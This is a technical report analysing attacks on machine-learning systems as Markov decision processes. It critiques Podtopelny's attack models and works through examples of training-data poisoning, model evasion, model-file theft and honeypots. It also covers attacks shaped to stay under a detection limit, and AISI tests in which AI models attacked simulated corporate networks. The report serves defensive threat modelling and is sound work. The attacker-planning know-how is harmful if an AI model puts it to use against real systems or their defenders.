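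In the MDP for this attack, the best policy goes from T1 (gathering information) to T2 (a first evasion of the model with altered data) and ends at T8. Podtopelny's list of tactics for this attack does not include T8. In the FSTEC numbering, T8 is spreading to other parts of the network and T10 is the harmful effect. Unless T8 means something else here, the best policy stops before the attacker does the intended damage.

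For the support-vector machine, he finds several possible routes, all with more moves, and concludes that it takes more effort to attack than the neural network.

His definition of an action is a problem for both models. The attacker can choose "allow", which means the tactic succeeds, or "not allow", which means it fails. These are outcomes of an attempt, and an attacker who could choose between them would always choose success.

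### Solving the nine-state model

For the support-vector machine, Podtopelny gives a reward for every move. The table below matches his state numbers to the stages in the order he lists them.

| State | Stage completed | Next moves and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathering information from open repositories | To 2: −3; to 3: −15 |
| 2 | Poisoning the training data | To 4: −7 |
| 3 | Publishing malicious datasets | To 4: −7 |
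| 4 | Evading the model | To 5: −4; to 6: −10; to 7: −6 |
| 5 | Access to a product that uses the model | To 8: −3 |
| 6 | Full access to the model | To 8: −9 |
| 7 | Lasting access to the system | To 8: −6 |
| 8 | Exfiltration | To 9: 30 |
| 9 | Harmful effect | End |

Podtopelny does not give the value of each route. The values below were calculated for this report from his rewards, with γ = 0.9 and every step assumed certain to succeed. The calculation works backwards from the end. State 8 is worth 30, so state 5 is worth −3 + 0.9 × 30 = 24, and state 4 is worth −4 + 0.9 × 24 = 17.6. State 2 is then worth 8.84, and state 1 about 4.96.

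| Route | Value without discounting | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-5-8-9 | 13 | 4.96 |
| 1-2-4-7-8-9 | 8 | 1.15 |
| 1-2-4-6-8-9 | 1 | −4.28 |
| 1-3-4-5-8-9 | 1 | −7.04 |
| 1-3-4-7-8-9 | −4 | −10.85 |
| 1-3-4-6-8-9 | −11 | −16.28 |

On the best route, the attacker poisons the training data, evades the model, reaches a product that uses it, exfiltrates data and causes harm. This attack is worth starting only if the attacker is patient, with a discount factor γ above about 0.81. At γ = 0.8, the best route is worth about −0.41, while not attacking is worth 0. The table doesn't include the option of not attacking, so an analyst who solved it as it stands would get an attack plan even for an attacker who should do nothing.

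Other inputs matter as much as γ. At γ = 0.9, the attack breaks even only if the final reward is at least about 22.4. The result also depends on the assumption that every step succeeds. Suppose instead that every step has the same chance of success, that the attacker incurs each step's negative reward whether or not the step works, and that a failure ends the attack. At γ = 0.9 and with the original final reward of 30, each step must then succeed about 92.5% of the time for the attacker to break even. Without reliable probabilities, Podtopelny's rewards are therefore not enough to determine whether the attack is worthwhile.

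They settle which route is best, but finding it hardly requires an MDP. At each fork, the lowest-cost move leads to later moves that cost no more than those on the other branches, so the same route is best at every γ above zero. Gaining full access to the model and moving on to exfiltration has a total cost of 19, compared with 7 through ordinary access to a product. Since every attacker in state 8 has the same prospects regardless of route, full access can never make up for its higher cost here, whereas the stolen model file did in the earlier example.

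### From vulnerability scores to probabilities

Podtopelny's general method takes transition probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Severity is different from the chance that an attempt succeeds. A base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do, so an easy flaw with limited consequences and a difficult flaw with serious ones can have similar scores. Even the part that measures ease of exploitation is a rating, not a success rate calculated from past attempts. *Predictive Cyber-security Analytics Framework* (2015) gives an example of a flaw with the maximum exploitability score of 10, but that score does not mean that every attempt to exploit the flaw works.

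CVSS also covers only part of an attack on machine learning. It is well suited to scoring a weak database password, but less suited to scoring a model's sensitivity to altered inputs, which is a property of what the model has learned. Podtopelny acknowledges that experts may have to supply the score when a vulnerability does not correspond clearly to a tactic.

To turn scores into probabilities, he divides each one by the total for all the vulnerabilities that the attacker can reach from the current state. If the only two reachable vulnerabilities have exploitability scores of 8 and 2, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) uses the same idea in a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no decisions. In such a model, these probabilities can serve as a guess about which vulnerability an attacker will try.

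In an MDP, the attacker is supposed to choose which flaw to exploit, but the shares make that choice random. They also misrepresent the effect of defences. If the defender makes both flaws harder to exploit and the scores fall from 8 and 2 to 4 and 1, the shares stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If the defender instead removes the flaw that scored 8, the other's share rises from 0.2 to 1, which wrongly implies that patching one flaw makes the other certain to work. Making each exploit a separate action, as in the conversion of an attack graph, avoids both problems.

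Another problem with the formula in Podtopelny's paper on network attacks is that it subtracts each share from 1. The flaw with a score of 8 therefore gets a probability of 0.2 and the one with a score of 2 gets 0.8, which makes the easier flaw the less likely one. The probabilities add up to 1 only when there are exactly two alternatives. With three they add up to 2, and a single alternative gets a probability of 0. The subtraction may be a misprint, since it contradicts the ordinary meaning of the scores.

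Podtopelny also says that the reward for a move should rise with the flaw's base score, so severity affects both the probability and the reward. If both are proportional to the score, the expected gain grows with its square, and a flaw with a score of 8 looks four times as attractive as one with a score of 4. The subtraction causes a different distortion. If the rewards equal the scores, two alternative flaws always have the same expected immediate gain. For example, flaws with scores of 8 and 2 both have an expected gain of 1.6 (0.2 × 8 and 0.8 × 2).

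Analysts can avoid the double counting by keeping the parts of the score that measure damage out of the probability. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) estimates probability from exploitability and damage from impact. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) bases its probabilities on the complexity of the attack alone. With either method, the analyst still has to assume that a rating corresponds to a particular chance of success.

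For the support-vector machine, Podtopelny instead derives the initial probabilities from the number of requests that a client application sends to the machine-learning system. He splits the probability evenly between interaction and no interaction for two of the nine states and enters 0 or 1 for the rest. Request counts measure how often somebody uses a service, so they cannot show how often attempts to poison its data succeed.

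His table of final probabilities also contains arithmetic errors. Its columns are actions and its rows are states. The entries for action a5 are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 1.05 instead of 1, and those for a3 add up to 2. The row for S1 doesn't add up to 1 either, but to 1.8. The table also has eleven states, S0 to S10, although the reward table has nine. An error of 0.05 could come from rounding or a misprint, but a total of 2 suggests that the table mixes different kinds of probability.

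### Does a longer route mean a safer model?

The comparison between the two victims depends on how Podtopelny drew their graphs. In the nine-state model, the attacker must pass through state 2 or 3, then state 4, then one of states 5 to 7, then states 8 and 9. All six routes therefore take five moves, and no choice of rewards or probabilities could make a complete attack shorter. The neural network's graph has different states and allows a route of two moves.

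The number of moves is a poor measure of effort. In the nine-state model, publishing malicious datasets is a single move with a cost of 15, more than the first three moves of the best route combined. Dividing a stage into smaller steps also changes a route's value through discounting. If the analyst added a free preparatory step before state 1, the value of the best route would fall from 4.96 to 4.46 at γ = 0.9, although the victim would be no better protected. As discussed earlier, setting γ for a fixed period of time avoids this problem.

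The paper gives little other evidence that the support-vector machine is harder to attack. Podtopelny argues that classical models are less sensitive to small changes in their inputs, but an earlier table rates the probability of a successful attack with altered inputs as "high" for both support-vector machines and neural networks. His experiment tested only neural networks. A fair comparison would use the same states and actions for both models and measure how often the same attack succeeds against each.

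### What an analyst can still use

The off-time mode is useful as a worst case. If the transition probabilities and rewards are right, an attacker with fewer actions or less knowledge cannot do better than the off-time attacker. If the off-time attacker's best plan has a negative value, the analyst can disregard the attack. A positive value does not show that a real attacker would find the plan.

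The trust states of the on-time mode are also worth keeping, because the success of poisoning may depend on how strictly the system will check the next batch of data, which a list of tactics does not record. An analyst can add a level of trust to the facts about the attacker's access. The reward table for the support-vector machine is still useful as an exercise, because it shows how to find the level of impatience or the failure rate at which an attack stops being worthwhile.

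Vetrov, Satsuta and Podtopelny (2026), in *Specifics of Detecting Training Data Compromise in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, develop the idea of trust using measured data. Their states describe how closely an analyst expects a new dataset to resemble a clean control set. The attacker earns a reward only if the poisoned data pass the check, and part of that reward is the damage to a model trained on those data. In a test on NSL-KDD, a public dataset of network traffic, they gave some of the training examples false labels. The model's AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.914 to 0.833 with 10% of the data poisoned and to 0.650 with 30%. An analyst can repeat this measurement on other data, which is a clear improvement on rewards based only on a ranking.

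The transition probabilities are still doubtful. Vetrov and colleagues run a statistical test on each column of the dataset. If a column does not differ significantly from the control set, they enter 1 − α as the probability that it matches, where α is the test's significance level, so α = 0.01 gives 99%. But the analyst chooses α before looking at the data, and it is the rate at which the test would wrongly flag clean data. Failing to find a difference does not make it 99% likely that the column is clean, or that an attacker's next batch will pass. Submitting many poisoned datasets to the same check and counting how many pass would give a more direct estimate.

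## How do an attacker's knowledge, skill and resources enter the model?

Adding bad actions does not weaken the modelled attacker, so an analyst who wants to describe a weaker, poorer or less informed one has to change other parts of the MDP. Analysts usually start with an attacker model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and resources. Goals and costs become rewards, which the next section covers. This section covers how the other assumptions fit the MDP.

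| Assumption | Part of the MDP | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Starting state and the actions available in each state | Only an attacker inside the network can try to copy the model file |
| Skill | Transition probabilities | A better attacker steals the file in 40% of attempts instead of 20% |
| Knowledge | What the policy may depend on | An attacker who can't tell which filter the victim uses can't tailor the input to it |
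| Budget | A limit on the number of steps, or a counter in the state | The attacker can send 100 queries |
| Patience | Discount factor γ | An attacker who needs results today has a low γ |

Skill affects the choice of plan as well as its value. In the earlier example, stealing the model file first was worth 6.27 and sending altered inputs blindly was worth 5.26. Doubling the attacker's skill at theft raises the value of the first plan to about 7.64. Doubling the attacker's skill at sending altered inputs blindly instead raises the value of the second plan to 7.14, and the attacker then does better without the theft.

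Some models treat skill as a condition for acting. In *Modeling attacker behavior in Cyber-Physical-Systems*, Rodriguez Gonzalez, Betancourt Osorio and colleagues (2022) based an MDP on ADVISE, an older method of evaluating security from the adversary's side. Each state is a row of ones and zeros showing which accesses, knowledge, skills and goals the attacker has. An attack step is available only when the attacker has everything it requires, and then succeeds with a fixed probability. This suits skills that people either have or lack, such as being able to write code for a particular controller, and knowledge that makes an action possible, such as a password. Knowledge that helps the attacker choose between possible actions, such as knowing which of two weaknesses the victim has, needs the treatment in the table.

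If a model limits the attacker's steps, its state should record how many remain, because the best action can depend on that number. Rodriguez Gonzalez and colleagues tested their model on an industrial control system and gave the attacker at most six steps. The trained attacker reached the goal in 62% of runs, but the state they describe does not record the steps remaining. To see why this can matter, suppose the attacker in the theft example has only two attempts, and ignore discounting. Two blind attempts are worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Trying the theft first is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, because the attacker can use the file if the theft works and send one blind input if it fails. With one attempt left, theft is worth nothing. The attacker should therefore steal with two attempts left and evade blindly with one, even if nothing else has changed. A policy can do both only if the state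 includes the number of attempts left.

The discount factor, γ, can express how much future rewards matter or serve as a mathematical convenience that makes the calculation converge, as Rodriguez Gonzalez and colleagues note, who used γ = 0.99 in Q-learning. A published γ therefore does not always describe the attacker's patience.

### White-, grey- and black-box access

Researchers in machine-learning security usually classify attackers by how much they can learn about the victim model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate exactly how a change in the input changes the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere between the two and might, for example, know the type of model but not its parameters.

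Labels such as "white-box" combine access with knowledge, which an MDP represents separately. White-box access adds actions, because the attacker can craft inputs without sending queries. It may also raise each attempt's probability of success, and it lets the policy depend on the victim's particular weaknesses.

The last effect can matter even if the actions and their chances of success stay the same. Suppose the attacker has two ways to evade a model. One works 80% of the time and the other 10%, but how the owner trained the model determines which is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Success has a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. A white-box attacker inspects the model, picks the better method and has an expected discounted reward of 9.76. A black-box attacker who picks one at random and sticks to it can expect the average of 9.76 and 5.26, which is 7.51.

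Solving an ordinary MDP assumes a white-box attacker by default, because the policy can depend on everything in the state and is computed from the true transition probabilities. If the analyst includes the victim's weakness in the state, the attacker knows about it. To model a black-box attacker, the analyst has to hide the weakness from the policy, which generally requires the partially observable models discussed later.

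An attacker's access can also change during an attack, as it did when Microsoft's red team took the model file, so a single access label may not describe the whole attack.

### The Russian regulator's attacker levels

FSTEC's 2021 threat-assessment method, which applies to information systems in general, sorts attackers into four levels of capability. Each level includes all the abilities of the one below. The right-hand column gives one way to translate the levels into an MDP.

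| Level | What the attacker can do | Change to the MDP |
|---|---|---|
| N1, basic | Use known flaws and free tools with little understanding of how they work | Only actions for documented flaws |
| N2, enhanced basic | Modify free tools and plan an attack independently | Higher chances of success and some undocumented flaws |
| N3, medium | Buy information about flaws, write tools and analyse code to find new flaws | New actions for buying and developing exploits |
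| N4, high | Study source code, plant backdoors in the supply chain and stay hidden for a long time | Nearly all actions, new starting states and less risk of detection |

The method separately classifies attackers as external or internal, by whether they already have access rights. In an MDP, this determines the starting state. The method also allows for collusion. If a foreign intelligence service recruits a system administrator, for example, the analyst has to combine their goals and capabilities. The combined attacker starts with the administrator's access and can take the actions available to the intelligence service.

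Because the levels are nested, an N3 attacker can follow any plan that an N2 attacker can. The value of the best attack therefore cannot fall as the level rises, if everything else stays the same. If that value is negative for N4, it is also negative for the other three levels, and the analyst can skip them.

The levels include no probabilities, so a modeller cannot calculate from them how much more an N3 attacker would achieve. Assigning a level also takes judgement. FSTEC's general table puts lone hackers at N1, but its worked example for a government information system puts them at N2. The level definitions also don't mention access to a machine-learning model. An N1 attacker with free tools and access to a public prediction service may be able to evade a model, while an N3 attacker without query access may first have to break in.

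### Attacking a system with several learned components

Many machines that use machine learning contain several models, each of which matters only in certain situations. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) model an attacker who can sometimes fool one of these models and wants to steer the whole machine into a target state. They assume the machine is controlled by a state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them.

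Their attacker is grey-box in a precise sense. The attacker knows the state machine completely but knows little about the learned models, and the missing knowledge becomes a probability. In state s, the attacker picks an action a† that the machine should take and succeeds in causing it with probability α(s, a†). If the attempt fails, the machine does what it would have done anyway. The attacker's estimate of that normal behaviour is P(a | s), the probability that the machine takes action a in state s when nobody interferes. The transition probabilities of the attacker's MDP are then

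T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†) · 1[T(s, a†) = s′] + (1 − α(s, a†)) · Σ P(a | s) · 1[T(s, a) = s′]

where T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the sum runs over all actions available in s, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is the chance that the manipulation works and leads to s′. The second is the chance that it fails and the machine goes to s′ by itself. If an attempt to make a car slow down works 30% of the time, and the car would have slowed down anyway 10% of the time, the total chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

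Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified self-driving car that has six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants the car to stop. From lane keeping, the attacker can try to push it towards decelerating or parking, and from either of those towards stopped. If the two routes are otherwise equal, the better choice in lane keeping depends on how easily the attacker can then stop the car from each state. The car may use different sensors in those two states, so the weakness of a model that reads engine data can determine what the attacker should do in lane keeping, even if the car doesn't use engine data there.

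In an invented example, either push out of lane keeping works half the time, and the attacker can then force a stop with probability 0.8 from decelerating but only 0.2 from parking. After a failure, the car stays in or returns to lane keeping. With a reward of 1 for stopping the car and γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is about 0.77 for always aiming for decelerating and about 0.40 for always aiming for parking. If the owner hardens the models used while decelerating until the 0.8 falls to 0.1, the attacker should switch to parking, although nothing about lane keeping has changed. Choi and colleagues write that the attacker favours the state with the smaller α, but this is probably a slip, because their equation implies the larger one.

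How hard the attack is also depends on how the car normally behaves. If the car tends to brake for hazards, the attacker only needs to fake a minor obstacle in front of the camera. If it tends to overtake, it will drive around the obstacle, so the attacker needs something harder, such as faking a blockage across several lanes.

If α = 1 everywhere, the second term of the equation disappears and the attacker controls every move, so the best attack is the shortest path to the target through the state machine. If α = 0 everywhere, the attacker has no influence and every policy has the same value. The MDP is useful between these extremes, where the attacker has to consider what the machine will do after a failed attempt.

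The paper is a work in progress, dated November 2026, and reports no attack on a real vehicle. Choi and colleagues list several limits. The probability α is fixed for each state and action, but a real attacker might see the input before deciding how to alter it. A failed manipulation leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged in the model, but in practice it could cause a third action that nobody intended. The model's attacker wants to reach the target as soon as possible, whereas a hard deadline would make the best action depend on the time left, as in the two-attempt example. Their simple reward also gives the attacker 1 for every step spent in the target state, so unless the analyst ends the process there, the attacker is also rewarded for keeping the car stopped.

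An analyst could estimate α by repeatedly attacking each component, and P(a | s) from records of ordinary operation. These estimates are a better basis for transition probabilities than severity scores.

### How skill compounds over many stages

Small differences in an attacker's skill lead to large differences in success when an attack has many stages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has data on this from a test called The Last Ones, in which an AI model attacks a simulated corporate network. Because the target is not a machine-learning system, the results concern how differences in skill compound over a long attack, not the security of any AI model.

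The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

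If each of the 32 steps independently succeeded with probability p, the attacker would finish with probability p³². A 30% completion rate would require p ≈ 96.3%, and a 60% rate would require p ≈ 98.4%, so a rise of about two percentage points per step would double the rate of completed attacks. An attacker who succeeded at 90% of steps would finish only about 3% of the time. Over five steps, the same improvement from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the completion rate only from 83% to 92%. Many recorded attacks on machine learning have about five steps or fewer, so a small gain in skill may raise their completion rate much less.

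The assumption of equal and independent steps is doubtful. If it held, and each failure ended the attempt, the first version of Mythos Preview would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, while the assumption predicts 12. This suggests that some late steps were much harder than the early ones. The estimated success rates also depend on the unit chosen. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, and with nine equal stages the same results would mean success rates of 87.5% and 94.5% per stage. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only ten attempts. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to 91.9% to 98.7% per step.

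These percentages also combine skill with budget. The AI model could retry a step until it had used 100 million tokens, the units of text that language models process, so 96.3% would be the chance of getting past a step within that budget, not on a single attempt. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit. In a separate set of shorter tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. An analyst who entered the capped result for the sixth task as a low success probability would have mistaken a small budget for a lack of skill.

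A later AISI test shows how access can also look like skill. The test used Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network in which nobody deliberately planted a route for the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside. In MDP terms, they began in a more advanced state than AISI intended, so the results cannot be used to estimate the chance of success from the outside.

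Neither test had a human or AI defender responding to the attack, and The Last Ones also had no penalty for setting off alerts. An analyst who took success probabilities from these tests would still need to estimate the risk of detection separately.

### Attackers who do not find the best plan

The MDP's solution is the best plan for an attacker who can work it out. Real attackers may look only a few steps ahead, make mistakes, or reason badly about what they see.

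Limited planning is the easiest of these to model. For an attacker who looks n steps ahead, the analyst starts value iteration at zero and stops it after n sweeps. In Podtopelny's nine-state model, the only positive reward comes on the fifth move. An attacker who looks four moves ahead sees only negative rewards and, if free to stay away, never starts, while one who looks five moves ahead sees the full value of 4.96. Long attacks with a late payoff are therefore less attractive to short-sighted attackers than to equally skilled attackers who plan further ahead.

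An attacker may also choose at random some of the time. If the attacker in the theft example tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between stealing the file and evading blindly, the position is worth about 5.86, compared with 6.27 under the best policy. Poor judgement lowers the value only slightly here because both actions offer a reasonable chance of progress.

*Towards Modelling Adaptive Attacker's Behaviour* (Krautsevich, Martinelli and Yautsiukhin, 2013) uses an MDP to model an attacker who is uncertain about the target system and tries other routes if the first cannot be completed. In the example with two ways to evade a model, the expected value is 7.51 for an attacker who sticks to one method, about 9.17 for one who switches after every failure, and 9.76 for one who knows the victim's weakness. Hiding details of the model therefore protects it much less against an attacker who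 adapts, at least when failed attempts carry no risk.

An attacker can also make sensible choices based on false beliefs. In *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, Shinde and Doshi (2024) simulate an attacker on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders use to observe intruders. The attacker doesn't know whether the defender is active or passive. An active defender intervenes on a real system but not on a honeypot, while a passive defender never intervenes.

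Suppose the attacker starts by thinking the defender is equally likely to be active or passive, and then sees no response. An attacker who recognises the honeypot stays at 50%, because either type of defender would have done nothing. An attacker who cannot distinguish honeypots from real systems raises the probability of a passive defender to two thirds, because an active defender would do nothing only half the time. Shinde and Doshi treat the second attacker's inference as a case of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation. They add confirmation bias by making the attacker give less weight to evidence against an existing belief. In their example, the defender then plants decoy files, which only an active defender would do. The probability of an active defender should rise from 33% to 74%, but the biased attacker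 raises it only to 60%.

In 100 simulated runs each, the rational attacker left the honeypot after an average of 2.37 steps and the attacker with both biases after 6.26. Bias is not the only cause of the difference, because the biased attacker also doesn't know that honeypots exist and expects the full reward for tampering with data on one. A rational attacker who didn't know about honeypots might also stay longer. Shinde and Doshi did not test the model on human attackers in these experiments.

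These assumptions can change which defence looks best. In the theft example, making the model file impossible to steal lowers the best attacker's value from 6.27 to 5.26, but has no effect on an attacker who would only have tried blind evasion. A honeypot, by contrast, may occupy a biased attacker for a long time but a well-informed one hardly at all. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect can calculate each defence's effect on both.

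## How does the choice of reward change the best attack?

Two attackers with the same access, skill and budget may attack the same system differently because they want different things. One may accept any risk of capture to steal a model, while another would rather give up than be identified. An MDP represents this difference in the reward, which usually takes one of five forms or a combination of them.

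| Form of reward | What the attacker gains or loses | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment only at the goal | A fixed sum for success | Someone who wants one result and has only time to lose |
| Damage minus cost | The harm done at each step, less the cost of the action | A saboteur with limited funds |
| Charge per step | The same amount off for every action | Someone who rents tools or pays helpers by the hour |
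| Penalty for detection | A loss when the defender catches the attacker | A criminal who fears arrest |
| Limit on detection | No loss, but the plan must keep the risk below a set level | An intelligence service that cannot afford exposure |

### One victim, two routes

An example with invented numbers shows how much the form of the reward matters. An attacker wants to evade a model and receives a reward of 10 for success. The attacker can attack directly or first build a surrogate model to practise on. The attack ends when it succeeds or the defender blocks the attacker.

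| Situation | Action | Succeeds | Blocked | Free to try again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Attack directly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Start | Build a surrogate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate built | Attack using the surrogate | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

When the attacker is rewarded only at the goal and γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 5.45. Once the attacker has the surrogate, the attack is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.15), or about 9.25. Building the surrogate first is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 9.25 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 7.57. The next table compares this case with three others. The surrogate route is better in the first and last cases, and the direct route in the other two.

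| γ | Cost per building step | Penalty for being blocked | Direct route | Surrogate route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 5.45 | 7.57 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 5.45 | 3.93 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 1.82 | 3.46 |

When the attacker is rewarded only for reaching the goal, the better route depends on the discount factor γ, as in the theft example. The surrogate route is better if γ is above about 0.67. The size of the reward doesn't matter, because raising it to 20 would double the value of both routes. An analyst who uses this form of reward therefore needs to know how much the attacker minds waiting, but not how much success is worth to the attacker.

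However, with this form of reward, an attacker with any chance of success always does at least as well by trying, because discounting shrinks a future gain but cannot turn it into a loss. To find out whether an attacker would stay away, the analyst has to include a possible loss in the reward.

### Damage, costs and charges

Bhattacharya, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward for each action to its gain minus its cost. In their demonstration, an attacker breaks into a building's control network and then falsifies temperature readings to make the occupants uncomfortable. The model does not discount future rewards, but the attacker still has a reason to hurry because the number of time periods is fixed, and reaching the sensors early gives more time to do damage.

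In their model, the attacker pays the cost of an action whether or not it succeeds, and this rule can change which attack is best. In the two-route example, a cost of 2 per building step makes the direct route better. If the attacker pays only when building succeeds, the surrogate route is worth 5.75 and remains the better choice. Charging for every attempt suits the cost of queries or rented computers, while charging only for success suits a supplier who is paid only for a working product.

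When building steps carry a penalty, the best attack also depends on the size of the reward for reaching the goal. If that reward is 20 and the penalty is 2 per building step, the surrogate route is worth 11.50 and the direct route 10.91. A more valuable target can therefore attract a better-prepared attack as well as more attackers.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe a greedy attacker as a baseline. This attacker first shortlists promising entry points, then always takes the available action with the highest gain minus cost, ignoring its chance of success. In the two-route example, this attacker would always choose the direct attack.

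With γ = 0.9, penalizing only the building steps makes the direct route better once the penalty exceeds about 1.16 per step. If attack steps carry the same penalty, the threshold rises to about 2.23, because the direct route also needs repeated attempts. When the penalty on every step is 3, neither route is worth starting. A uniform penalty therefore deters this attacker more readily than it changes the attacker's route.

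Damage is harder to define than cost. One solution is to use the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so that the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers who maximise a reward of their own and note that this often means minimising the victim's value. Reversing the sign gives a worst case for the victim, because no attacker with the same access and information can do more harm, whatever their motive. But it may predict an attacker's behaviour poorly. For example, a thief who copies a model wants it to keep working and may avoid damage that would prompt an investigation.

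### Detection as a price or as a limit

In the two-route example, a blocked attacker already loses any chance of a later success, so a penalty represents further losses, such as arrest or the exposure of tools that the attacker wanted to reuse. With a building cost of 2 and γ = 0.9, a penalty above about 4.8 makes the surrogate route better, because each attack on that route is a quarter as likely to get the attacker blocked. A penalty above 15 makes the direct route not worth taking, but the surrogate route remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches about 83, so harsher punishment would mostly push this attacker towards the surrogate route.

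*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) expresses the same trade-off as a weighted sum. The attacker's objective combines the loss of performance with a measure of stealth, and λ is the weight on the loss of performance. By changing λ, an analyst can describe attackers ranging from reckless to very cautious.

Some attackers have a limit instead of a price. The attacker in *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) has to move a physical system to a chosen state while meeting a condition on avoiding detection. When the attack is an MDP, adding such a condition gives a constrained MDP. The attacker looks for the policy π that achieves

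maximum V(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

where V(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected total of a second quantity, such as the chance of being blocked, and d is the limit.

In the example, with the building cost still at 2 and γ = 1, C(π) is the probability that the defender ever blocks the attacker. The direct route is worth 6.00 and has a 40% risk of being blocked. The surrogate route is worth 5.41 and has a risk of about 5.9%. An attacker with no limit on this risk would attack directly. With a limit of 20%, the best policy is to choose at random before starting, attacking directly 41% of the time and building a surrogate 59% of the time. That policy is worth about 5.66 and has a risk of exactly 20%.

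An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic best policy, but a constrained MDP may not. Replacing the constraint with a penalty would not produce the same behaviour. The attacker would always attack directly if the penalty were below about 1.72, and always build if it were higher. At the threshold, the two routes have equal value, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any particular mixture.

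Under the random policy, the risk limit holds only on average over many operations, and 41% of those operations run a 40% risk. A criminal group that attacks hundreds of companies may accept this, but an intelligence service with a single important target would refuse any route with a risk above 20%. To model the intelligence service, the analyst should remove the direct route and solve the remaining decision process.

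The analyst also has to decide how to measure detectability. Many models limit the size of each change the attacker makes, assuming that small changes go unnoticed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that this doesn't guarantee stealth. Their attacker intercepts a controller's commands and replaces them. Even if each replacement is close to the original, some transitions between the system's states will start to occur unusually often or rarely, which a defender can notice over time.

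Russo and Proutiere therefore limit the average evidence per step that a defender can use to distinguish an attack from normal operation. This limit matters to an attacker because it affects how long the attack can go on before anyone notices. If the defender allows only rare false alarms, halving the average evidence per step roughly doubles the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve.

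### When deception pays

The cost of preparation can also determine when an attacker switches from cooperation to deception. Abri and colleagues studied this for social engineering, in which the attacker manipulates a person into revealing sensitive information. The attacker can cooperate with the target, which builds trust, or deceive them. In four case studies with simulations, Abri and colleagues varied the cost of each kind of action and calculated the best policy.

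The attacker's best policy was to cooperate as much as possible when the cost of cooperation was low (10%, for example), and to deceive earlier when it was high (50%, for example), to avoid the cost of further contact. The best policy also depended on the cost of deception and on how much risk the attacker could tolerate.

The earlier example of an attacker who supplies training data has the same kind of turning point. Winning the system's trust first was the better plan when sending legitimate data had a cost of 1, but deceiving immediately is better if that cost is more than 1.6. When good behaviour has a low cost, a defender therefore learns little about a data supplier's intentions from a long period of it.

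Abri and colleagues chose the costs for their case studies, so the results describe how a rational attacker would respond to those costs, not how often real attackers cooperate. In a master's project supervised by Abri, *Reinforcement Learning and Hidden Markov Models*, Sachithanandam (2024) trained learning programs on an MDP of a social-engineering attacker. Sachithanandam then treated the best actions as visible signs of the attacker's hidden state and used them to estimate the sequence of states. This estimate can help a defender judge how far an attack has progressed, provided the assumed reward is right.

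### Bonuses for completed stages

If the reward comes only at the end of an attack, a program that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to find that attack, because random attempts seldom get that far. Adding a small reward for each completed stage, called reward shaping, can help, but it can also change which attack is best.

In the case with a building cost of 2 and γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 5.45 and the surrogate route 3.93. If the analyst adds a bonus of 2 for completing the surrogate, just to mark progress, the surrogate route rises to 5.75 and becomes the best attack. The attacker's aims haven't changed, so the program now learns the wrong plan.

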